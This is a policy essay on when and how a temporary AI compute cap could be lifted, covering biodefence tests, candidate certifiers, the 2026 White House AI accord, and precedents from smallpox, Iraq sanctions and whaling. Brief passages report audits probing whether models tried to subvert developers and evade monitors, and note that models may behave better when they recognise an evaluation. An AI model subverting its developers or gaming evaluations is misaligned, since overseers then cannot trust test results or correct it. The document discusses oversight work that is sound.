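Under the 3/n rule, a random sample of n people has a 95% chance of including at least one infected person when about 3/n of the population is infected. With 3,000 swabs a day, a city of ten million would reach that chance only once 0.1% of its population, or 10,000 people, were infected. Having the same chance at 1,000 infections would take about 30,000 swabs a day, even if the laboratory never missed an infection. Testing wastewater is cheaper because one sample covers thousands of people, but each infected person contributes only a faint signal.

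Delays matter as much as sample size. If the laboratory takes a week to sequence a sample and report the result, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold in the meantime.

Testers could check the whole system by adding simulated traces of an unfamiliar virus to the data, without warning the analysts, and timing the response. They would also have to set a limit on false alarms, since a system that raised the alarm every week would pass easily, but people would learn to ignore it.

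*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats Covid-19 as a stress test that revealed failures in disease monitoring. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) lists limited early detection among the persistent problems that outbreaks in 2025 exposed.

### A hundred days

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal for responding to a new pandemic threat. Within 100 days, regulators should have approved rapid tests and authorised a first treatment and a vaccine that is ready for large-scale production. For Covid-19, the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, estimates in *100 Days Mission* that meeting the goal could have prevented nearly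 800 million infections in lower-middle-income countries by the end of 2021.

The Secretariat, which tracks the goal, concluded in January 2026 that it is "not yet achievable in many areas". Across the 13 diseases on its scorecard, only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of human trials since the previous edition. In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for Covid-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases. Funding for adaptable technologies, which developers could use against an unknown disease, rose by 21%, but most of this money came from the US government. mRNA is one of the most adaptable technologies, and in August 2025 the government cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million.

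The scorecard tracks money, products in development and scientific groundwork. It does not measure how many days a response would take, so a country could improve its score without responding any faster. A better test would be a rehearsal in which developers receive the genome of a harmless virus without notice and have to produce a diagnostic test and a vaccine ready for human trials. The rehearsal could not show how long those trials would take in an emergency.

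Whoever sets the pass mark would also have to define when the clock starts and stops. One passage of the Secretariat's report starts it when a threat is identified, and another starts it when the threat is declared. In 2020 the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an emergency 19 days after the virus's genome was published. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 80-fold in that time. Stopping the clock at authorisation leaves out production and delivery, and IFP points out that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate Covid-19 vaccine coverage.

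Even a perfect 100-day vaccine response would come too late by itself. If an outbreak began with 1,000 cases and doubled every three days, it would in theory infect everyone on Earth in about 69 days. If other measures slowed the doubling time to 30 days, there would be only about 10,000 cases by day 100. Vaccines therefore depend on other defences to slow the spread from the first day, before anyone has studied the disease.

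### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators are masks that seal against the face and filter out fine particles. They matter most for the people who keep hospitals, power, water and food supplies running, because those services could otherwise fail even in places with few cases.

In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, the common disposable type, or about 0.3% of the 3.5 billion that a severe pandemic might require in a year. Suppose a country has ten million essential workers who each use one disposable respirator per shift for 100 shifts. It would need a billion respirators, and if they last five years in storage, it would have to replace 200 million a year to stay ready. With reusable respirators, it would need only ten million masks and a supply of filters. Inspectors should check that a random sample of the stockpiled respirators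 still work and fit, since a respirator with a gap at the cheek protects poorly.

Cleaner air protects even people who take no action. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles from it, and far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that disables microbes but barely penetrates skin. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to how fast it is removed. If a classroom gets the equivalent of two roomfuls of clean air an hour, adding filters that supply six more cuts the amount of virus to a quarter. This matches the fourfold reduction in Buterin's estimate of what layered defences could achieve.

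Filters reduce total transmission less than they reduce infections in the rooms where they are installed. If 60% of infections happen in rooms with the new filters, and the filters cut those infections by 75%, total transmission falls by 45%. Each case then infects an average of 1.65 people instead of 3, and transmission must fall by another 40% to stop the outbreak growing. Filters also help less when two people talk face to face.

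One possible pass mark is Standard 241, a voluntary standard for controlling airborne infection that ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published in 2023. It specifies 20 litres of clean air per second for each person in a classroom when the risk of infection is high. For 25 people in a room of 180 cubic metres, that is ten air changes an hour. Inspectors can measure the rate by releasing harmless particles and timing how quickly they disappear.

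Far-UVC could reach such levels easily, at least in a laboratory. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that lamps in a room-sized chamber cleared airborne bacteria as fast as 184 air changes an hour would. Results in occupied buildings may be much weaker. When Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, respiratory infections fell by about 12% on one measure, but the main comparison showed no statistically significant effect. The pass mark should therefore depend on illness rates as well as air flow.

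### Why a pass could mislead

Pandemic defences are rarely used, and ten years without a pandemic is no evidence that they would work. By the 3/n rule, it shows only that the yearly chance of a pandemic is probably below 30%. Certifiers of smallpox eradication could look for remaining cases, but a certifier of biodefence would have to predict the response to a disease that may not exist yet.

Drills help, but staff usually know when one is coming, and a manager who hesitates to close a school during a drill puts no lives at risk. The Secretariat says coordination and rapid activation remain under-tested. Drills should be unannounced. They should also cover many regions at once, because a deliberate outbreak could begin in several places and leave no unaffected region to lend staff or equipment.

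A country's defences can also decay after it passes the test. Respirators deteriorate, filters clog, trained people change jobs, and governments cut budgets once an emergency is forgotten. The Secretariat describes research funding as reactive, rising during an outbreak and falling afterwards. A government eager to lift a compute cap could fill its warehouses for the inspection and then let the stock expire. To discourage this, passing could require several years of funding in advance and repeated random inspections after the cap is lifted.

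The inspectors' funding can also lapse. The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027, and there is no agreement on who will run its scorecard after that. Many other bodies that monitor pandemic preparedness are due to finish between 2026 and 2028.

Ordinary illness reduces these problems for some defences. Flu and colds return every winter, so researchers can check whether schools with cleaner air have fewer absences and whether surveillance detects each season's strains promptly. There is no such yearly test for a vaccine factory or a store of respirators.

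### The countries that scored well in 2019

The best-known attempt to score preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, which NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published in October 2019, a few months before Covid-19 spread. It ranked the United States first of 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second. Both later had far more Covid-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which ranked 35th.

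Many people concluded that the index was worthless. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022, *The Lancet*) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

In *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) disputed the first reading. Poorer countries recorded a smaller share of their Covid-19 deaths, which made them look more successful than they were. They also have younger populations. Suppose a disease kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of younger infected people. If infection is equally common at all ages, a country where 20% of people are over 65 loses 1.08% of those infected, while one where 3% are over 65 loses about 0.25%. The older country's death rate is more than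 four times as high even if both responded equally well.

After adjusting for both problems, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. Several of them had worked on the index and so had an interest in the result, but the adjustments are reasonable and the raw comparison was clearly unfair. The United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

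The two papers measure different outcomes, so both can be right. Laboratories, plans and trained staff probably save lives on average, but a country can have them and still fail if its leaders delay or its people ignore the advice. An average relationship across countries is not enough for an exit criterion, because governments need to know whether the particular countries that matter are ready. The index was wrong about the country it ranked first. Its creators had also warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, so ranking first did not mean a country was ready.

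### Easy to write, slow to meet

Testing biodefences avoids some of the worst problems of the other two tests. A filter works the same way whether or not it is being tested, unlike an AI model, which may behave better when it recognises an evaluation. No discovery would stop a good filter from catching particles, in the way that a newly discovered software flaw can expose millions of computers in a day. DNA screening and vaccines are closer to software in this respect, because they depend on what defenders know about the threat.

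Respirators and clean air do little against diseases that are not airborne, and Buterin concedes that his estimate leaves out some possible biological threats. If MIRI is right that some attacks have no practical defence, a country could meet every pass mark in the table and still face a serious risk.

Meeting them would also take a long time. If owners upgrade 5% of buildings a year, reaching 80% takes 16 years. At 20% a year, it takes four. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold back today's capabilities for about four years if algorithms improve threefold a year, but for only about two if they improve tenfold. To reach 80% within two years, owners would have to upgrade 40% of buildings a year.

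Governments could require different defences for different increases in the cap. Reusable respirators and better surveillance might be achievable within a couple of years, so they could be conditions for the first increase, with clean air in most shared buildings required for a later one. The first increase would then carry more biological risk than if all the defences were in place. Governments would have to weigh that risk against the chance that the cap stops being effective before enough buildings have air filters.

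## Who could certify that the criteria are met

A certifier is the person or body whose finding that an exit criterion is met has legal or practical effect. Certifying readiness involves measuring the defences, judging whether the measurements are good enough, and deciding whether to lift the limits. If testers run 300,000 trials of a model without seeing a serious failure, someone still has to judge what those trials show about larger models that nobody has built, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

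One body often does most of this, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5. When the US government then intervened, outsiders could not tell whether it and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. Clearer test reports would help. OpenAI recommends that a report state which claim the test was designed to support, so that readers can judge whether the results support it.

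### Why lifting the limits is a political choice

Let p be the chance that the defences are ready. If they are not, lifting the limits does harm E. If they are, keeping the limits until the next review does harm L. Lifting is the better choice when (1 − p)E < pL, or

p > E / (E + L).

If lifting too early is nine times as bad as waiting for another review, officials should lift the limits once they are more than 90% sure that the defences are ready. If it is 99 times as bad, they should wait until they are more than 99% sure. Two governments that are both 95% sure could therefore make opposite decisions without either misreading the evidence.

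Scientists can estimate p, but the ratio of E to L is partly a value judgement. Strategy also affects the decision. The AI Futures Project would let the United States relax its ceiling on risk if China sped up, whether or not American models had become safer.

Finke expects governments to disagree with an expert council for similar reasons. Governments may be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and they might refuse to join a treaty that let the council overrule them. Experts should therefore report a probability and their reasons, because if they only say that the defences are "ready", they have already chosen how much risk to accept.

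### The candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Access | Legitimacy | What it can do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Highest on their own models | Low | Complete, but only to their own models | Low | Test their models and withhold them |
| Private auditors | High, but few people have the skills | Medium, because companies usually pay them | Whatever the contract allows | Low to medium | Assess companies that invite them |
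| Government institutes | High | Fairly high from companies, low from ministers | By voluntary agreement | Medium at home, low in rival countries | Test models before release |
| Academy or expert council | Broad | High if nobody packs it | Mostly published evidence | Medium | Review research and advise |
| Treaty body | None yet | Depends on who appoints and votes | Could include inspections | High among its members | Nothing, because none exists for AI |
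| Legislature | Low | Exposed to lobbying and elections | Can compel testimony | Highest at home | Pass and repeal laws |

AI companies know their models best, but they also profit from a passing result. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a shared standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis proposed the idea, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police one another under government supervision. Such a body could stop one careless company, but it would be a poor judge of whether to lift limits that all its members wanted removed.

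The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An executive order in June offered national security agencies an early look at the models most capable of hacking. But companies take part voluntarily, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). OpenAI has proposed a plan that would strengthen CAISI and override state AI laws, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

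The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the most useful evidence on alignment and hacking, but it too relies on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. Both institutes answer to ministers, who may want a particular result. China would be unlikely to accept findings from either, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept a Chinese institute's.

An expert council could draw members from both the United States and China. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its job is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Finke suggests surveying AI researchers in both countries to find out where they already agree, but expects contradictory answers and no clear majority for now. A council appointed today might therefore be unable to agree on a finding.

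*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most developed plan for a treaty body. An international agency would certify each country's system for regulating AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Because the agency would certify regulators, it would need different staff to inspect hospital networks or air filters. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be longer than a compute cap would last.

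A legislature can hold hearings and weigh benefits against risks on behalf of voters, but it needs others to explain the evidence. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and would be poorly equipped to judge a safety case. It still has the best claim of any American body to decide how much risk the country should accept.

### The auditors in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX now have to arrange outside scrutiny under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should have: controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls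 work, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord contained no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- **By 31 December 2026:** Each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls.
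- **By 31 January 2027:** Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

The board meeting is a weaker commitment than the rest, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes it only as an "aim". The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

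The quality of the auditors is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the startup AIUC has published a framework for AI safety audits. But Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them, and the head of the evaluation firm Apollo Research told the Senate in September that tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

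OpenAI's arrangements illustrate what the auditors might do. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), and it presents these agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes how six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

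Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the resulting gaps affect its conclusions. It can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

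These are decent terms for measuring. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. METR can set its own priorities, but at first only within one large training run. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they will end in mid-March, six weeks after the date by which OpenAI's board committee aims to review compliance.

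The accord's auditors could supply evidence about alignment for an exit criterion. They would have to do much more to certify that the criterion had been met, because the accord sets no pass mark and covers only the companies that signed. It also includes no assessment of whether anyone outside those companies could withstand an attack.

Auditors need the public's trust as well as access. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Those ties don't make a measurement wrong, but politicians would struggle to justify a hard decision with a finding that much of the public dismisses.

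### How well experts and AI systems judge safety work

An independent certifier with full access still has to be able to tell good safety work from bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on this by having them choose between safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

On a test this size, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and it was the best of several, which makes a lucky score more likely. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, these results don't prove that the newer models are worse judges, but they give no sign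 of improvement.

The human figure is more encouraging for an expert council. If each of five experts is right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right about 92% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because safety researchers read the same papers and many have worked for the same few companies. Five copies of one AI model might be no more accurate than a single copy.

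The experts' labels are also opinions, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would lead to safer AI. Choosing the better of two proposals is probably easier than deciding whether finished research is good enough to justify lifting a cap, so 77% may overstate how well human certifiers would do too. For now, certifiers can use AI to run trials and search records, but they have little reason to let it judge whether the results are good enough, especially when that judgment decides whether companies may build its more powerful successors.

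### Smallpox and the search for missed cases

The best precedent for a scientific finding that ended a control is the certification that smallpox had been eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. Before certifying a formerly infected country as free of the disease, it required at least two years without a known case, with local surveillance good enough to detect one.

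The two-year period was based on the biology of smallpox. An infected person usually passes the virus on within two or three weeks, so over that time an outbreak would have had to pass through about 35 people in succession without anyone noticing. The virus has no animal host, and many survivors have visible scars.

Governments had reasons to hide smallpox cases, so WHO sent international commissions of outside experts to check. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), the official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, describes how the commissions went through local records and visited places where surveillance was weak. Searchers looked for pockmarks on young children, which would reveal a recent outbreak that officials had missed, and laboratories tested samples from people with similar rashes. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a case spread from person to person.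 Nobody could claim it, because the last natural case had occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

The certifiers still had to use judgement. In August 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and later died. She worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory, and the certifiers treated her case as a laboratory infection, so they did not restart the two-year count. A global commission signed its finding that smallpox was gone on 9 December 1979, and the World Health Assembly, where all WHO's member states vote, accepted it in May 1980.

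Field workers and laboratories had taken the measurements, and the commissions had judged them. Each government then decided when to stop vaccinating its own people. A government that was still worried could continue without forcing its neighbours to do the same. The global commission also recommended keeping enough vaccine for 200 million people in case it was wrong.

The safety of lifting a compute cap would be harder to certify than the eradication of smallpox, and the cap would also be harder to lift. Surviving smallpox would have kept causing visible cases, whereas a cap prevents anyone from training the models whose safety is in question. Countries also could not easily decide separately whether to lift the cap, because a dangerous model trained in one country could do harm everywhere.

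### Iraq and the reverse veto

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Resolution 687, passed in April 1991 after Iraq's defeat, set a specific criterion for ending the ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil. The Council had to approve a compensation scheme and agree that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from UNSCOM, a new UN commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the disarmament. The standard for ending the ban on imports was vaguer, and the Council was to review that ban every 60 days in light of Iraq's general conduct.

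The inspectors could report that Iraq had disarmed, but only the Security Council could agree that it had. Agreement required nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. Any permanent member can therefore stop the Council from ending something it has already begun, a power that the lawyer David Caron (1993) called a "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*.

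American leaders made clear that disarmament might not be enough to end the sanctions on Iraq. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want them lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that they should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. This weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate, since it could disarm completely and gain nothing. France and Russia pressed for relief, and in 1998 Russia failed to persuade the Council to close the nuclear part of the case. Everyone knew that the United States would veto any resolution to lift the sanctions, so it never had to cast that veto.

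But the veto also guarded against lifting the sanctions too early. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. If the export ban had ended in 1994, it would have ended while a factory built to make such weapons was still standing. UNSCOM had the factory destroyed in 1996.

Iraq also bore the burden of proof. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and could not document their destruction, so gaps in its records counted against it for years. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year.

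The voting rule mattered more than the inspectors' test. If the sanctions on Iraq had expired each year unless the Security Council renewed them, Russia or France could have ended them in the mid-1990s by vetoing renewal, on the same evidence. In 1999 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. Each extension would have needed another vote, so any permanent member could have brought the sanctions back with a veto, as it later could under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iraq kept the inspectors out until 2002, and the suspension never began.

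### Votes and interests under a compute cap

MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China the same power, because its Executive Council could raise the cap only by consensus. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose each country has an independent 70% chance of wanting the cap to end after a favourable finding by experts, and a 10% chance after an unfavourable one.

| Voting rule | Cap ends after a favourable finding | Cap ends after an unfavourable finding |
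|---|---|---|
| Ending the cap takes both votes | 49% | 1% |
| Keeping the cap takes both votes | 91% | 19% |
| Overruling the experts takes both votes | 91% | 1% |

The evidence and the governments' opinions are the same in every row. The first rule often keeps a cap in place when it should end, and the second sometimes lifts a cap that is still needed. The third does best because the finding determines what happens if the two countries disagree.

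The third rule has a precedent. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have had to adopt rulings in trade disputes unless all of them agree not to. The United States could not block individual rulings, so it blocked appointments to the appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. A government that opposes a compute cap, or wants to keep it too long, could likewise block appointments to an expert council, so the treaty would need a way to fill empty seats without everyone's consent.

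People would also try to influence the finding. AI companies that wanted to train larger models would gain from an early pass, while rivals that were behind would gain from a delay that gave them time to catch up. A company that had trained the best model before the cap began might also gain from a delay, because nobody could legally train a much larger one. Finke warns that some would spend money to keep an agreement in force even after AI development had become safe. If one of the conditions required a particular country to join a global AI project, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

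The certifier's own interests depend on who pays it. A private auditor that wants a company's business next year may be too lenient. The staff of a treaty body may be too strict, because they would lose their jobs if the cap ended and be blamed if they approved a defence that failed. If they wrongly refused, people would die for lack of medicines that would otherwise have been invented, but hardly anyone would trace those deaths to the certifier.

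### Remedies

**Splitting the roles** would match each job to a suitable candidate. Auditors and government institutes could measure, an expert council could judge, and legislatures or treaty members could decide. Anyone who wanted a particular result would have to influence several bodies, and it would be easier to tell disagreements about evidence from disagreements about values. But the split works only if the findings affect what happens next. The roles were largely split in Iraq too, and it did not help because the UN Security Council was free to ignore what the inspectors found.

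**Publishing dissents** takes little effort and would reveal disagreements that are lost when risk estimates are averaged. Apollo's right to report that OpenAI has refused to confirm something serves a similar purpose. A single dissenter should not be able to block a finding, or governments would appoint people for their willingness to dissent. Some dissenters will also be unable to explain their reasons in public because their evidence would help attackers.

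**Paid challengers** look for mistakes that the certifier missed, as villagers did when WHO offered a reward for reporting smallpox. The prize has to be large enough to justify the work. A villager only had to report a rash, but finding a hidden flaw in a model might take $500,000 of work with a 5% chance of success. A prize below $10 million would not cover the expected cost, so if nobody claimed it, that would be weak evidence of safety. Claims also have to be easy to check. A laboratory could confirm smallpox, but a company and a challenger may disagree about whether a model's answer was dangerous. The certifier could also wrongly fail a defence, so it could pay people to show when a failure was due only to a badly designed test.

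**Fixed deadlines for a finding** stop a certifier from delaying indefinitely. The Security Council reviewed its sanctions every 60 days but did not have to reach a finding, and the sanctions continued. A better rule would give the certifier six months to answer "ready", "not ready" or "cannot tell", with reasons. Whoever gains from "cannot tell" will be tempted to obstruct the work. A government that likes the cap can turn inspectors away if that answer keeps the cap in place, and a company can withhold its records if that answer ends it. The rule should therefore count missing evidence against whoever withheld it.

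**A stated burden of proof** determines whether the cap stays when the certifier cannot tell if the criteria are met, which may be most of the time. At first, those who want to lift the cap should bear the burden, because the evidence will be thin and a catastrophe could be irreversible. Iraq's experience suggests also stating how sure the certifier must be and what evidence would count, such as 95% confidence based on a published list of tests. Otherwise a company could be required to prove that its models will never misbehave, which no amount of testing could show.

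The burden of proof could later move to those who want to keep the cap, perhaps after eight years. By then better algorithms would have made the cap much less protective, so ending it would add less risk, while people would still be missing whatever benefits it held back. But anyone who wanted the cap gone could refuse to cooperate and wait out the eight years. To prevent this, time during which a government or company obstructed the certifier should not count towards the eight years.

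## Why temporary controls outlast their reasons

Eight years would be a long time for a temporary cap, but some temporary controls have lasted far longer. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was in its 47th year in June 2026. One country's veto can keep a control in place, as it did with the sanctions on Iraq. Controls can also outlast their reasons in other ways, and an exit clause that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

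### What crises leave behind

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US federal government grew in the 20th century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and took on new powers. According to a Hoover Institution summary of the argument, the government gave up much of this power afterwards but never returned to where it had started, a pattern Higgs called the ratchet effect.

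In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), Higgs explains why governments gain new powers so quickly in a crisis. In normal times, organised opponents can block most proposals. In a crisis, frightened people demand that the government do something, though few know what. Officials then bring out plans they already had. Higgs's example is the Patriot Act of 2001, mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted. Interest groups do the same, and stop opposing each other's plans in return for getting their own. When the crisis ends, some of the new agencies survive under other names, courts treat the crisis rulings as precedents, and the public has become used to a larger government.

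The theory is hard to test because Higgs compares the government's size with the path it would have followed without the crisis, which nobody can observe. The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed a similar effect for public spending in 1961, and later statistical tests gave mixed results. Some large expansions, such as the creation of Medicare in 1965, were not responses to a crisis. A power can also survive because it is useful. Federal deposit insurance dates from the Depression, but it still has a purpose because bank runs still happen.

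The ratchet also describes the government as a whole, so it can be real even if most individual controls end. The United States dropped nearly all its wartime rationing and price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War. For compute, the theory predicts that governments would eventually lift a cap but keep the chip register, the inspectors and the legal power to shut down a data centre. These would make the cap easier to restore in an emergency. They would also help a government that wanted to favour some companies or watch others, long after people had forgotten why the register was created.

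### Renewal by default

The one-year limit on American national emergencies rarely ends them. A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. The president needs no vote or new evidence to do this. Congress can also end an emergency, but since 1985 it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

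Iran freed its American hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the 1979 national emergency, according to Little (2025). Little counted around 40 national emergencies in force in January 2025. *How Many Times Trump's Predecessors Declared a National Emergency* (Lucas, 2019) had counted 32 six years earlier.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. Nine were still in force in June 2026:

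| Subject | Declared | Full years in force by 24 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government property | November 1979 | 46 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | November 1994 | 31 |
| Iranian oil development | March 1995 | 31 |
| Narcotics traffickers | October 1995 | 30 |
| Ships and Cuba | March 1996 | 30 |
| Sudan | November 1997 | 28 |
| Western Balkans | June 2001 | 24 |
| Export control regulations | August 2001 | 24 |
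| Attacks of 11 September | September 2001 | 24 |

The emergency over export controls is the closest example to limits on computing power. The law behind the American export rules kept expiring, so presidents declared emergencies to keep the rules in force. This one is the sixth with the same title. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, which is now the main authority for the chip rules. That removed the chief reason for the emergency, but the president renewed it again in August 2025. Renewing it takes a page of text, while ending it would require lawyers to check what else depends on it.

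A temporary measure may continue even after a government misses the deadline to renew it. President Obama renewed the 1995 Iran emergency early, in January 2017, so the one-year renewal ran out in January 2018. The next notice came two months late but still continued the emergency.

A compute cap would cost much more than most of these emergencies, so more people would push to end it. But if one office could renew the cap each year by restating that AI is dangerous, the yearly deadline would do little to prevent the cap from being kept too long.

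### Who gets the blame

An official who lifts a control too early may have to answer for a disaster with identifiable victims, but people who lose out because a control stays too long often never find out.

A dispute over American surveillance law illustrates the resulting attitude. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, did not think the lapse of a major surveillance power in June 2026 was a horrific risk. But he said it was "irresponsible to accept any risk" that Congress could remove by renewing the law, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). By that standard, no safety measure could end, because keeping it always removes some risk.

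Under the previous section's rule for lifting a cap, if the harm from lifting too early (E) is nine times the harm from waiting needlessly (L), officials need to be 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, sure that the defences are ready. An official who is blamed for all of E but only a tenth of L will wait until they are 9 / (9 + 0.1), or about 99%, sure. If the evidence supports 95% confidence, the official is safer keeping the cap even though the public would be better off without it. If the official takes no blame for waiting, L drops out of the calculation and the official will wait for certainty.

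Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, says that regulators usually prevent the bad things they are supposed to prevent, but also many good things. Its best example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose slow and expensive approvals keep drugs safe while some patients die waiting. Its nuclear example is weaker. It credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, with preventing any major accident, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. It also overstates the commission's effect in claiming that it stopped all construction. Dozens of reactors already planned or under way opened after 1975, and high costs discouraged utilities from ordering more.

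Officials can also be blamed for delay. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest against slow drug approvals, and the agency went on to create faster routes for treating serious diseases. Those patients knew what they were waiting for, but nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a medicine that a larger AI model might have invented, so they cannot organise in the same way. The companies that want to build the model would lobby hard to lift a cap. An official might therefore face public blame for lifting it and commercial pressure to do so, neither of which would depend much on whether the defences were ready.

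### When the purpose changes

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Many supporters argued that scientists knew too little about the remaining whales to set safe limits. The Commission was to assess the decision's effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and consider other limits.

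Its scientists then worked out a cautious way to calculate catch limits, called the Revised Management Procedure. It uses estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches, and allows no hunting of any stock below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested the procedure in simulations with deliberately poor data. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994, but would not use it until governments had also agreed on a system of inspection, which they never did.

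By then many members opposed killing whales at all, so a safe catch limit no longer answered their objection. They could keep the ban because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 2018 Japan proposed resuming commercial whaling and lost by 27 votes to 41, when it needed 51 to win. Japan left the Commission the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

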